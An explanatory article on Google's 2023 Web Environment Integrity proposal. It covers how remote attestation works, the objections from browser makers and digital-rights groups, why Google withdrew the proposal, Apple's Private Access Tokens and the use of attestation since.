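# Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal: its design, its withdrawal in 2023 and remote attestation since

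## What did Google propose, and how would it have worked?

In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), a browser feature that would let a website request signed proof that a visitor's device and software were trustworthy. Browser makers, digital-rights groups and some engineers on Chromium, the open-source project Google's Chrome browser is built on, objected that sites would use it to shut out unapproved browsers and operating systems. Google dropped the proposal on 2 November 2023.

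### Remote attestation

WEI would have brought remote attestation to the web, giving a distant server signed evidence about the hardware and software a device is running. Websites ordinarily have no such evidence. A browser sends each server a short description of itself and its device, but nothing forces the description to be accurate. *WEI?*, a 2023 article from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, an American digital-rights group), gives a typical description, of a Google Pixel 4 running version 116 of Chrome. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003) describes online banks that claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer, and the bank could not tell.

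Remote attestation closes that loophole by removing the owner's control over the answer. The device leaves the factory with a signing key inside protected hardware, either a separate chip or an isolated part of the main processor. As the device starts up, that hardware can record a cryptographic hash of the software that loads. The hash is a fixed-length number computed from the code, and any change to the code produces a different number. On request, the hardware signs the record, and the server checks the signature with a matching public key.

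An owner who has replaced the operating system cannot hide this from the server by altering the record. The new software produces a different hash, editing the record invalidates its signature, and signing a new record requires a key that the owner cannot extract. The owner can still decline to send anything, but as Schoen pointed out, a site can turn away everyone who declines. Eric Rescorla, an internet-security engineer who had worked at Mozilla, noted in Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* that "trusted" hardware in this sense means hardware controlled by the manufacturer rather than the user. The user may have no reason to trust this hardware, even though the website does.

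A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show whether the software is any good, so somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable. WEI gave that job to an attester, which would judge the device and sign a token containing its verdict for the website. In WEI's first version, the attester would have been Google Play, Google's app store and services layer on Android.

None of this identifies a person. In a September 2023 statement, the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet standards, distinguished attestation from logging in. Logging in verifies a user or a user's credential and works with any software that supports the login method, whereas attestation restricts which software may take part (IAB, 2023).

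### The trusted computing dispute of 2002–2003

Engineers and activists had argued over the same technique twenty years earlier. In July 2002, Microsoft described Palladium, a set of security features for Windows and new PC hardware (Microsoft, 2002). Its manager said the project began when a few employees tried to protect online films. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), whose backers included Microsoft, Intel and IBM, produced a parallel hardware specification. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that such machines would give final control of a PC to whoever wrote its software. For instance, a studio could release a film only to players whose makers had accepted its conditions.

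Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, wanted to keep the hardware but add an "Owner Override", which would let an owner who was physically at the machine make it attest to any software the owner chose. An early version of the idea appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). A bank could still learn that a virus had altered a customer's PC, but not that the customer had switched browsers. Schoen conceded that attestation could then no longer stop cheating in network games or make a stranger's computer safe to rely on. He reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies had so far resisted the idea. It would have been no use to Google in 2023 either, because in most of the cases WEI addressed, the person suspected of cheating owns the device.

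### The problem WEI addressed

*Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023), which four Google engineers published in April, began with situations in which a website needs to know what sort of machine it is dealing with. Advertisers will pay for people to see their ads, but not bots. Social network readers want to know that real people made a post popular. Online game players want their opponents' software to follow the rules, and banks want to detect malicious programs that imitate their apps. *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023), the public mailing-list thread that announced the work to Chromium developers in May, added the example of fans who lose concert tickets to large numbers of fake users.

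Much of this abuse consists of one machine posing as many people, according to W3C's *Fighting fraud without fingerprinting* (2023), the outline of a session that Google's engineers led that September at the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body. Sites commonly caught such machines by fingerprinting, which means collecting enough details, such as installed fonts and screen size, to recognise an individual device. The same details let companies track people from site to site. Because a browser cannot tell which purpose a site is using them for, browser makers were cutting off these signals for everyone. Wiser cited the retirement of third-party cookies, the small files that let one company recognise a visitor across many sites, as a reason for urgency. The engineers argued that without a replacement for these signals, sites would become less able to stop fraud or start making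 access harder for honest visitors.

WEI would have given websites one reliable but coarse signal in place of many revealing ones. The explainer's term for coarse is "low entropy", where entropy is the amount of information a signal conveys. If an attester grades devices low, medium or high, and each grade is equally common, the verdict carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, so this verdict cannot identify anyone, whereas a full fingerprint very nearly can.

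### One visit to a ticket shop

At least three parties take part: the web page in the visitor's browser, the attester, and the website's server. Suppose a shop at tickets.example sells concert seats, and a customer opens the site in Chrome on an ordinary Android phone.

1. The customer picks two seats and presses "buy". The shop's server issues a one-time request number, 678, and the page calls `navigator.getEnvironmentIntegrity()` with a text such as `/buy?seats=14C,14D&requestID=678`. This text is the content binding, the data that ties the token to one particular request.
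2. The browser joins the content binding to the shop's own web address and hashes the result. Wiser, in *Web Environment Integrity*, the draft specification, gives the formula as SHA-256(content binding + ";" + origin), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and the origin is the site's address. The attester receives the hash and not the address itself.
3. The attester judges the phone. It puts its verdict and the hash into a token, signs the token with its private key and returns it. The whole thing takes up about 500 bytes.
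4. The page sends the purchase request to the shop's server with the token attached.
5. The server looks up which attester issued the token and whether the shop trusts that attester. It checks the signature against the attester's public key, checks that the token is recent and not a repeat, and recomputes the hash from step 2 to see that it matches this order.
6. The shop decides what to do. It might sell the seats at once, set a puzzle or refuse. If it wants more, its server can also ask the attester for extra signals, for example whether this phone has been suspiciously busy.

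The checks in step 5 have to run on the shop's server, because visitors can alter any code that runs in their own browser.

In theory, a token copied on its way to the shop would be almost useless to a thief. If the thief attached it to an order for different seats or used it at another shop, the hash would no longer match, because it was computed from both the order and the shop's web address. Sending the identical order again would fail the check for repeats, and changing the token would break its signature.

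The steps above would not stop a ticket tout with a genuine phone from using it to request thousands of fresh tokens, each for a new order, and passing them to many automated browsers. Rescorla made this point on Educated Guesswork, arguing that a favourable verdict shows that an attacker could afford one approved device, and that modern hardware can produce attestations very fast.

An honest customer might also use an unapproved system, such as a phone running GrapheneOS instead of the certified version of Android that came with the device. Either the attester would return an unfavourable verdict, or the call would fail with an error and the page would get no token. The customer could not change the verdict without breaking the signature, and a token signed with the customer's own key would not come from an attester the shop trusts. The shop would decide whether to sell this customer a ticket.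 The engineers were considering a holdback, which would deliberately withhold attestation from a share of eligible visitors to discourage sites from rejecting everyone without it, but they had not committed to one.

### What the token would contain

Wiser and colleagues were sure of some of the token's contents, undecided about others, and firmly against one.

| Information | Status in April 2023 | Purpose |
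|---|---|---|
| Attester's identity, such as "Google Play" | Certain | Lets the site decide whether to trust the verdict |
| Verdict on the device | Certain | Shows whether the attester considers the device trustworthy |
| Finer grades of verdict | Undecided | Would cover more uses without locking out older devices |
| Identity of the browser, such as org.mozilla.firefox | Undecided | Would show which program asked for the token |
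| An indicator for rate limiting | Undecided | Would expose one device making too many requests |
| A unique device ID that sites could read | Ruled out | Would let sites track individuals |

The undecided items affected which kinds of abuse the proposal could stop. With only the attester's identity and a device verdict, the tout could get past the shop's checks with a single phone. A rate-limiting indicator would raise the tout's costs by requiring more phones, though Rescorla doubted that anyone could set the limit without catching people who simply browse a lot. The indicator would not stop a game cheat, who needs only one device and runs the wrong software on it. To catch the cheat, the attestation has to cover the browser itself, and a site that knows exactly which browser a visitor uses can also refuse browsers it dislikes. The engineers acknowledged that risk and suggested, as one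 alternative, that the attester report only whether it recommended the browser. A new browser would then have to convince a few attesters rather than every website.

The draft specification was even less detailed. It defined the function call and the hash, but the entries for "web environment" and "content binding" read "TODO", as did the criteria for acceptable browsers and the section on privacy. It left the attester to decide what made a device trustworthy.

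### Goals, limits and privacy

The explainer set four goals. Servers should be able to judge whether a device is authentic and accurately represents its software and traffic. The system should hold up against determined attackers over the long term. It should create no new way to track users across sites, and browsers without attestation should still be able to browse the web. Wiser pointed to that last goal in May, when a developer with a rooted phone (one whose owner has full control of the operating system) complained of being locked out. Wiser said he shared the worry, and that preventing such lockouts was "easier said than done".

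The proposal's non-goals included interfering with what a browser does, such as running extensions. Users could keep using any extensions their browser allowed, and even a modified browser could request a token. Other non-goals were making verdicts checkable inside the browser and offering the feature on pages without a secure connection.

To protect privacy, browsers would give attesters no information about the sites a person visits. Even with a coarse verdict, a token may contain unique cryptographic keys, which two sites could compare to recognise the same visitor. The browser would therefore keep the state behind its tokens separate for each site, and separate between normal and private browsing. Users could reset this state and opt out of attesters they disliked.

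Other protections were still being researched. The engineers wanted to split the attester's work between two independent organisations, so that the one issuing the token could verify that the other had kept its answer coarse. They also wanted to inspect a limited number of attestations to find wrong verdicts. For this reason, they did not adopt Private Access Tokens, a similar system from Apple and the internet-services company Cloudflare. Its tokens are fully masked, so the attester gets no feedback from websites about its mistakes.

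Google planned to start with Android alone, in Chrome and in WebView, the Android component that shows web pages inside an app. Each operating system needs its own attester, and Android already had the Play Integrity API, which apps use to get a similar verdict from Google. The engineers proposed looser rules for WebView because the surrounding app could already obtain more detailed attestations than they would allow on the open web.

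### Attestation in AI chips

Researchers and lawmakers have since proposed remote attestation for AI chips. Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls, according to an estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secure processor that would attest to a chip's location from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers attestation of use, for example that a training run stayed under a computing limit, and says it still needs research. The US Chip Security Act, a bill of May 2025, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion, such as location signals or on-site inspections. Congress was still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill in November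 2026, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a sponsor of the bill said that representatives of the chipmaker Nvidia had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

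## What were the objections, and how well do they hold up?

### Shutting out browsers and operating systems

Mozilla, Vivaldi and EFF feared that websites would turn away visitors whose browser or operating system lacked an attester's approval. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, argued that any browser that follows the web's common standards can take part without asking permission, so no single company decides which devices and browsers may connect. It opposed WEI for contradicting that principle, in a statement written by Brian Grinstead, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. A forum user, trashhalo, reposted the statement in *Mozilla Standards Positions Opposes Web Integrity API*.

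Vivaldi's *What’s happening with Google’s new “dangerous” Web-Environment-Integrity specification* focused on who would approve browsers. With Google Play as the attester, Google would be judging its rivals' browsers on its own platform. Vivaldi, a smaller browser maker, expected Microsoft and Apple to do the same on Windows and Macs, and saw no obvious attester for Linux. It thought refusing to support WEI would not help, because any site that required a token would then reject Vivaldi's users. Google could have forced adoption by requiring tokens on its own sites, or on every site that carries its ads. That was speculation about Google's plans, and Vivaldi thought EU law would probably prevent this, though perhaps too slowly.

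Wiser and colleagues had acknowledged the risk for both operating systems and browsers, and proposed that attesters offer the same service to every browser that met certain baseline requirements. This would have helped a new browser on Android, but not a new operating system. Yoav Weiss, one of the engineers who approve new Chromium features, thought the browser's identity was the riskiest item in the token. Browsers built on Chromium often have to call themselves Chrome for sites to work properly, and a signed identity would reveal that they aren't Chrome.

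Wiser largely conceded this point in a July comment, reproduced in a forum post titled *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*. He described a token that would not identify the browser, a question the April explainer had left open. Sites could still have excluded operating systems, since each shop would decide whether to serve a customer on GrapheneOS. The design therefore allowed exclusion, and the objection relies on prediction only in assuming that sites would have practised it. EFF thought many would, recalling when sites told visitors which browser and version of Windows to run. Users on the mailing list added that some Android apps already blocked phones like theirs.

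Google's own prediction, that sites deprived of fingerprinting would add sign-in gates and more puzzles, has come true. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes registration walls, block pages and endless CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from bots) for visitors who use a private window or a VPN. AI systems now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. But the same evidence also supports EFF. Mozilla reports that many sites accept losing some honest visitors if it reduces abuse, and those sites would have been the most likely to refuse visitors without tokens.

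Mozilla's 2023 statement also objected to the aim of detecting "non-human traffic". Screen readers, testing tools and the crawlers used by web archives and search engines are all software that reads pages meant for people. Wiser answered that users would still be free to use accessibility features. That would probably have been true of a screen reader on an approved phone, but an archive's crawler runs on a server, which would have had no attester in WEI's first version.

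### Control over ad blockers, extensions and developer tools

Other critics worried about what approved visitors could still do. Peter Snyder of the browser maker Brave wrote in *“Web Environment Integrity”: Locking Down the Web* that WEI would move power from users to large websites, including Google's. He linked it to Google's earlier changes to browser extensions, which he said had crippled leading ad blockers such as uBlock Origin. Brave builds its browser on Chromium but said it would leave WEI out.

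Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, replied in Wiser's mailing-list thread and asked Google to retract the proposal. He compared it to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying films and music. Extensions and developer tools let users change what a page does, so Palmer expected publishers to start rejecting browsers that had them. He thought publishers might succeed because Chrome already had no extensions on phones, which were the largest class of device. Dana Jansens, another Chromium developer, argued that a server on an open web never needs to trust the browser, and that WEI would let sites force their preferences on the browser.

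Wiser replied that WEI wasn't DRM because it didn't lock down content, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The explainer had also included a promise not to interfere with browser extensions.

Wiser was right if the token covers only the device. A verdict on a phone contains nothing about ad blockers, so a site couldn't use it to detect one. But such a token also wouldn't reveal the game cheat or a fake banking app, which a bank can't detect without knowing which app is calling. Vivaldi pointed out that extensions can also automate clicks and typing, and concluded that either WEI would be useless or Google would eventually restrict extensions too.

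The ad-blocking objection is a prediction about a later version of WEI. In a post on Educated Guesswork, Rescorla gave two reasons to take it seriously. Many sites already try to detect ad blockers and refuse service to people who use them, so they would have a large financial incentive to use attestation for the same purpose. The explainer also didn't really rule out this use, though it didn't list it.

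His other reason was the precedent of Encrypted Media Extensions, which put a closed decryption module inside the browser. Netflix and other streaming services proposed them in the early 2010s because they were unwilling to use the web's ordinary video player, which let viewers save the films. The proposal was very controversial, but every major browser eventually adopted it. Rescorla, who was at Mozilla at the time, recalled that Mozilla gave in because Firefox users would otherwise have switched browsers to watch videos. Brave, which promised to leave WEI out, might have come under the same pressure.

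### Rescorla's dilemma

Rescorla mainly argued that WEI would either do little against abuse or close the web. If the token covers only the device, the ticket tout from the previous section can use one genuine phone to get tokens for a farm of bots. If it also covers the software, the site can catch more kinds of cheating, but only by refusing software it doesn't recognise.

Under the second option, a site would need a list of approved browsers, approved extensions and probably approved settings. Firefox has hundreds of settings, some of which might let a user do things a site dislikes, and each extension changes the browser further. An attester could truthfully report "Firefox with unknown modifications", but a game site could not rely on that report, because one of the modifications might be the cheat. The operating system would also have to be locked down, because a modified one can tamper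 with the browser. Anyone who had built their own browser would be excluded.

A rate limit would partly solve this problem. If each phone may obtain 100 tokens a day, a tout who wants to make 10,000 requests on the day tickets go on sale needs 100 phones instead of one. The added cost depends on the price of the phones. Google's Philipp Pfeiffenberger said at the September 2023 W3C session that a limit tied to a $1,000 device costs an attacker more than one tied to a $1 device. An attacker would presumably buy the cheapest phone that passes, and could use it again for the next concert.

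Lauren Liberda, a developer who joined the mailing-list discussion, expected a market in tokens to appear. Services that solve CAPTCHAs already charged at most €2.80 per thousand, and Liberda thought attestation would only raise the price. But a higher price might still stop some kinds of fraud. Each fake ad view earns very little, so a small extra cost can remove the profit, whereas a tout selling good concert tickets can absorb it.

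Rescorla's argument is decisive against a token with a device verdict and no rate limit, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about how websites would behave. It is weaker against a version that has a rate limit and isn't meant to catch cheats. Rescorla accepted that such a system was possible and compared it to Apple's Private Access Tokens, which he considered bad but less bad than WEI. Mozilla also dislikes Apple's system, but wrote in 2026 that the system had shown rate limits to be an effective tool for sites.

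### Genuine devices and genuine users

Google wanted to detect inauthentic users, such as bots and click farms, by checking the integrity of devices. Justin Schuh, who joined the thread as an independent observer with some background in the problem, doubted that detecting these users had to depend on device integrity.

The check fails honest people with rooted phones and passes dishonest people with approved ones. Palmer noted that attackers can cheaply hire people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and that those people may have ordinary phones. Rick Byers, a Chromium leader who was sympathetic to the project, similarly pointed out that he could connect a fully attested device to a bot-controlled monitor, keyboard and mouse and have AI imitate a person.

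Schuh asked why Google couldn't extend Privacy Pass instead. In that protocol, a user passes a check once, such as a CAPTCHA, and receives a batch of tokens to use on other sites. The sites can check that a token is valid but can't connect it to the person who received it. Google had turned down similar tokens because they gave attesters no feedback, but Schuh wanted a fuller explanation of why a narrow extension of the protocol couldn't provide it.

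By September, Pfeiffenberger had moved much closer to Schuh's position. He told the W3C session that the aim was to find something scarce to count against, ideally without limiting people's choice of platform. He said it should work even if "you unlock bootloader, hack your motherboard, whatever".

Mozilla's PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) is an attempt at such a system. Mozilla began sketching it at a W3C workshop in May 2026 with Cloudflare, the Chrome team and others. The scarce thing can be anything an attacker cannot cheaply acquire in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. A VPN company, for instance, could give each subscriber a few endorsements. When a subscriber visits a news site, the browser exchanges one for a credential containing a hidden counter. The news site can raise or lower the counter based on the visitor's behavior, but it sees only whether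 the visitor is within the limit. It doesn't learn who provided the endorsement, or what hardware and software the visitor uses.

Because of that secrecy, a site can't tell a strong endorsement from a weak one, so it has to give every newcomer only the access that the weakest would justify. Sites might also accept endorsements from only a few well-known companies, which would become new gatekeepers. Mozilla says that many details are unsettled and that the system still needs rigorous security analysis. PACT supports Schuh's claim that rate limits don't require approved devices, but nobody has yet shown that it works against real attackers.

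### Would holdback have worked?

Google's main answer to the exclusion objection was holdback. For a small percentage of device-site pairs, the device would behave as though it didn't support WEI. The site would receive no token and couldn't tell whether the visitor had an unapproved system, had opted out or had been held back at random. In July, Wiser suggested holding back 5% or 10% of pairs.

Suppose people make 100,000 visits to a shop's website, 95% of them from devices that can attest. Bots make another 5,000 visits, none with attestation. The shop considers blocking every visit that arrives without a token.

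| Holdback | Human visits without a token | Bots' share of all visits without a token | Human visits rejected if the shop blocks them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 9,750 | 34% | 9.75% |
| 10% | 14,500 | 26% | 14.5% |

With a 10% holdback, 9,500 of the 95,000 attestable visits lose their tokens, which raises the number of human visits without one from 5,000 to 14,500. Blocking visits without tokens still stops all 5,000 bots, but it now rejects almost three human visits for each bot instead of one. About two-thirds of the rejected human visits come from ordinary, approved devices, whereas without holdback the shop would lose only customers with unusual or outdated systems, whom it might be willing to ignore.

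Holdback weakens fraud detection for the same reason. A missing token means a 50% chance of a bot in the first row and only about 26% in the last. In May 2023, Wiser told Byers that bad actors would hide in the holdback by sending no token, and that anti-fraud companies had already said a holdback would make WEI less valuable to them. Byers answered that the same problem arises with anyone whose browser doesn't support WEI, so a site could never treat a missing token as proof of fraud. Fingerprinting also gives only probabilities. He suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it as long as the feature proved useful and no harm appeared. But a large holdback discourages the lockouts that Google would be looking for, so they might appear only after it had shrunk.

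A 14.5% loss would deter some sites more than others. A newspaper funded by advertising would lose readers and income, but a shop selling tickets to a concert certain to sell out would lose nothing, because other customers would buy the seats. Google's claim that holdback would prevent lockouts and the critics' fears were therefore both predictions about how websites would behave.

EFF suggested that sites could get around holdback by telling visitors to reset their browser data until they received a token. In the example, suppose that each of the 9,500 held-back visits comes from a different customer and that each reset gives a new draw at the same odds. After one reset each, only 950 of them would still lack a token, and blocking would reject about 6% of human visits, close to the figure with no holdback. Google could have made the holdback survive a reset, but the explainer included a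 promise that, for privacy, users could clear the state behind their tokens.

Holdback would also have done little about unequal treatment. An online shop could admit everyone but give a puzzle to each visitor without a token. Most people with approved phones would rarely see one, while a GrapheneOS user would get one at every such shop. According to the explainer, holdback would encourage this milder use of attestation, which reduces friction for attested visitors.

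Dominic Farolino, another Chromium developer, worried that Google might apply holdback in Chrome but not in WebView. Sites would then try to work out whether a visitor was using Chrome or WebView, because a missing token in WebView would be a perfect signal. Palmer thought that holdback would cancel what little security WEI offered and still fail to prevent lockouts.

EFF also saw a conflict of interest in letting Google choose the percentage. A small holdback would let Google authenticate more ad clicks and charge more for them, while a large one would mainly help developers of competing browsers. Pfeiffenberger acknowledged at the W3C session in September that holdback "didn't go far enough". He said that users could override it and that neither they nor browser makers had any incentive to keep it. Users whose browsers withheld tokens would face more puzzles and refusals than users whose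 browsers always sent them.

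## Why did Google withdraw it?

### From first draft to withdrawal

Google's engineers had discussed the idea in public for more than a year before most critics heard of it. In April 2022, Pfeiffenberger opened a proposal called "Device Integrity Attestation through the Browser" in W3C's Anti-Fraud Community Group, according to a W3C mailing-list digest (2022). Wiser and colleagues wrote the first draft of the explainer on 25 April 2023, and the group discussed it three days later.

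On 8 May, Wiser posted the notice of intent to prototype. He suspected the browser side of the design would not be very controversial and expected more debate about how attesters would issue tokens. Only three other people replied that month, and nobody posted between 18 May and 18 July.

The draft specification came out on 21 July. Critics filled the project's repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with objections and personal abuse. The engineers then restricted comments to people who had already contributed, and added a code of conduct. They had also been adding prototype code, switched off by default, to Chromium, and that month they prepared it for a trial on real websites.

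On 28 July, Byers wrote in Wiser's thread that some opponents were using physical threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). He had told the team to ignore any forum that tolerated such behaviour. He added that the attacks made him more likely to support stronger safety features, because he suspected some came from criminals whose business WEI would disrupt. Later that day he apologised for wording that could suggest he thought all opponents were criminals.

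A commenter posting as Billy Bob replied that the threats were wrong, but so was silencing everyone else. He complained that Google had closed the channels for feedback while it kept adding code to Chromium. Mike Taylor, another Chromium developer, answered that the mailing list was open to him and that Chromium always prototypes features in public. The list's moderators published this complaint and harsher ones. But under Byers's advice, someone who had objected politely on GitHub could expect to be ignored along with the abusers.

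The team said little after that. On 21 September, Anton Bershanskyi, a developer, noticed that Chrome's public feature tracker listed WEI as having "no active development", and asked whether Google would remove the code. Wiser replied on 2 November that Google was no longer pursuing WEI, had archived the repository and would remove the code from Chromium.

### Approval inside Chromium

Google pays for most of Chromium's development, but the project's rules didn't let Wiser's team offer WEI to websites without approval. The team was free to write a prototype, but to test it on live sites it needed permission from Chromium's API owners, a group of senior developers that includes people from outside Google. Such a test, called an origin trial, lets sites use an unfinished feature for a limited time, with a cap on usage.

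Three API owners raised objections in the thread. One was Weiss, who disliked the idea of signing the browser's identity. Another was Alex Russell of Microsoft, who asked on 22 July for a substantial rework:

- He wanted the team to consult W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features. In May, the team had not yet requested a review.
- The explainer listed uses such as detecting fake engagement without showing how WEI would achieve them. Russell asked for sample code for each use, and for an account of how far the API could really help.
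- He asked whether other browser engines could implement it, and whether users would have to consent.
- He also asked whether success would entrench the two companies that dominate mobile computing, and make life harder for anyone building a new operating system.

The explainer implied that most shopping, social and gaming traffic might eventually use WEI, so Russell thought the proposal had to meet an extremely high standard. He still promised to defend the team's freedom to keep working on it.

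Byers, the third, was blunter, writing on 28 July that the proposal did not yet meet the minimum standard for upholding Chromium's values and was "not something I'd personally approve". He still wanted experiments in combating fake traffic, and believed that the team was taking time to rethink the framing and perhaps the core design. On 7 August, Russell added that a proposal could not pass Chromium's approval process while its needs and risks were so unclear.

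These objections are the best-supported explanation for the withdrawal, although they were not a formal vote. They came from people whose approval the team needed, shortly before visible work stopped. Byers and Russell had both invited a redesign, but one that satisfied them might not have left much of WEI. By September, Pfeiffenberger was looking for a system that would work even on a modified device, which is the kind of device an attester is meant to detect. He presented that aim at a meeting whose minutes list 62 attendees, including staff from Apple, Meta and Visa (W3C, 2023).

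### Other explanations

Google attributed the withdrawal to feedback. Wiser wrote that the team had carefully considered "all your feedback", and Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023), published the same day, included a similar sentence. Google did not identify a decisive objection in either statement, so its account is compatible with almost any other explanation.

Mozilla, Vivaldi and Brave had refused to support WEI, but as Vivaldi had recognised, they probably couldn't have stopped it, because Chrome alone had more than 60% of the browser market. The refusals probably mattered more inside Chromium, where they made it harder to give Russell a reassuring answer about other browsers.

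The effect of public anger is harder to assess. Byers insisted that any change of direction would come from respectful comments and not from intimidation. He had good reason to say this whether or not it was true, since admitting otherwise would have rewarded the people making threats. He also said the team needed to recover from the stress. The wider protest may have influenced the API owners too. In May, Byers had worried about people who build their own browsers, but he mostly discussed how to adjust a holdback. After the July protests, he said for the first time that he wouldn't approve the proposal. The timing fits the idea that the protests made the decision seem more important to him, though by then he had also read another two months of arguments.

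Some commentators suspected antitrust pressure. The forum post *The Chrome team says they’re not going to pursue Web Integrity but…* presented this as something to "wildly speculate" about. Critics in the mailing-list thread had brought up European fines against Google, and Russell's question about the two dominant mobile companies was partly about competition. But neither withdrawal statement mentions regulators, and no Google engineer in the thread cited them as a reason. Regulators may have worried Google's managers in private, but there is no evidence that they influenced this decision.

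### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple had already released Private Access Tokens with much less protest. Engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Fastly (another company that delivers websites) had drafted the protocol together. One version, *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), dates from October 2021. Apple and its partners announced the tokens in June 2022 and released them to the public with iOS 16 on 12 September, according to Cloudflare's *Verify Apple devices with no installed software* (2022).

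Suppose the ticket shop uses Cloudflare and a customer visits it in Safari on an iPhone.

1. Safari requests a page. Cloudflare, acting for the shop, refuses the request and sends back a challenge that asks for a token.
2. Safari sends part of the challenge to Apple's attester, together with details of the device that the operating system has verified.
3. Apple checks that the hardware is genuine and that the customer's iCloud account is in good standing. It can also check whether the device has been requesting tokens too often.
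4. If the device passes, Apple asks an issuer that the shop trusts to create a signed token. Cloudflare can fill this role as well.
5. Safari repeats its request with the token attached, and the customer gets in without solving a CAPTCHA.

Apple knows which device it approved but not which site the customer is visiting. Tatoris and Guerreiro's *Private Access Tokens*, published when Cloudflare announced the system, explains that Cloudflare knows the site but receives none of the device data. The shop learns from the token only that a trusted attester has approved the device.

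This separation was also why WEI's engineers rejected the design. Suppose the shop discovers that bots with valid tokens bought 500 seats. It can't tell Apple which devices were responsible, because the tokens don't identify them, and Apple can't look up which of its approvals were used at that shop. An honest customer whom Apple wrongly turned down is equally hard to trace. Wiser and colleagues argued that attackers keep changing their methods, so an attester that never learns of its mistakes will get worse. The inspections they wanted instead would have kept some of the link between site and device that Apple's design removes.

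### Why Apple's tokens drew little protest

One explanation is market share. HTTP Toolkit's *Apple already shipped attestation on the web, and we barely noticed*, written during the WEI dispute, put Safari at about 20% of the market and all Chromium-based browsers at over 70%. A site that required Apple's tokens would lose roughly four-fifths of its visitors. If Chromium browsers could also attest, it would lose only about a tenth, which far more sites might accept. Liberda made the same argument in the Chromium thread. Rescorla agreed, in Educated Guesswork's *Private Access Tokens, also not great*, that Apple's limited reach discouraged sites from requiring tokens, and warned that this would change if Android and Windows added something similar.

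Russell thought this underestimated Apple. He argued that wealthy people overwhelmingly carry iPhones, and that Apple's system already covered 89% of revenue for many businesses, though he gave no source for the figure. Even if he was right, that is mainly a reason for sites to treat Apple's customers well, because a site that turned everyone else away would still lose most of its audience.

Daniel Shumway, another participant, thought people had paid less attention to Apple. In his view, users distrust Google more and watch its proposals more closely, and Chromium's open process lets them do so. He considered Apple's tokens dangerous too and regretted that they had met so little resistance. HTTP Toolkit's title supports him, because people who barely noticed a feature can't have judged it harmless based on its market share. But openness can't be the whole explanation, since WEI was also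 public from April to July 2023 and drew only a handful of comments.

The tokens were also narrower than some versions of WEI. Mozilla later called WEI "the blunt version" of device attestation because it covered the browser as well as the device and operating system, although Google's engineers had left open whether it would cover the browser. But Russell thought Apple's system attested to the underlying device in exactly the way WEI proposed. The companies also presented the systems differently. Cloudflare promised iPhone and Mac users an end to nearly all its CAPTCHAs, whereas the first use in WEI's explainer was proving to advertisers that a human had seen an ad.

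Market share best explains why Apple's tokens did less harm, but it doesn't explain why so few people discussed them. Shumway's account is a more convincing explanation for the lack of discussion, together with the fact that the tokens work invisibly and spare users a chore.

### The WebView Media Integrity API

On the day it withdrew WEI, Google announced another attestation API for web content, the Android WebView Media Integrity API, for video and audio that apps show through WebView. An app can read and change a page inside its own WebView and intercept what the user does there. A dishonest app could therefore alter a video company's player or misrepresent where the video came from. Honest apps could already pass the results of their own attestation checks to the video company, but Google considered that process neither simple nor scalable.

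The new API would let the company's embedded player request a verdict on the device and the app containing the player. The verdict would contain no user or device identifiers, and the app could withhold its name. Google said it had no plans to extend the API beyond embedded media or beyond WebView.

| | WEI | Private Access Tokens | WebView Media Integrity API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Chrome and WebView on Android, at first | Apple devices | WebView inside Android apps |
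| Who can ask for a verdict | Any website with a secure connection | Websites, often through Cloudflare or Fastly | Selected providers of embedded media, at first |
| What the asker learns | A verdict on the device, and possibly the browser's identity | That a trusted attester approved the device | Verdicts on the device and app, and the app's name unless the app hides it |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in November 2023 | Released in September 2022 | Pilot planned for early 2024 |

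The narrower scope removed the threat to rival browsers, because people visiting websites in Firefox or Brave would never encounter the API. Wiser and colleagues had argued in April that WebView raised fewer worries about lock-in. The threat to alternative Android systems remained, because the API depends on Google Mobile Services, the package of Google software that comes with certified Android. A provider that required a verdict would shut out any phone without that package. Google announced no holdback for the API.

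Byers welcomed the change as a practical next step outside Chromium, but he expected the original problem to return. Native apps and Safari on iPhones could already provide evidence about the device, and he thought the web on Android might eventually need to do the same to access the same content.

Google moved quickly on the pilot. By 29 November 2023 it had added a setting to the software library that developers use to control WebView, and the stable version followed on 24 January 2024, according to Google's *Webkit* (2025). The setting lets an app disable the API or hide the app's identity, for all sites or particular ones. Google still described the API as experimental. The library's later release notes, including Google's *Webkit* (2026), which runs to July of that year, list no removal of the setting, but they don't show how many media companies use the API.

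## Where has attestation spread since 2023?

### The Play Integrity API

Google's Play Integrity API, the Android counterpart to WEI, lets a developer check whether an app is running unmodified on a certified phone. It replaced SafetyNet, which Google deprecated in 2022 and shut down in January 2025, according to Google's *About the SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation*.

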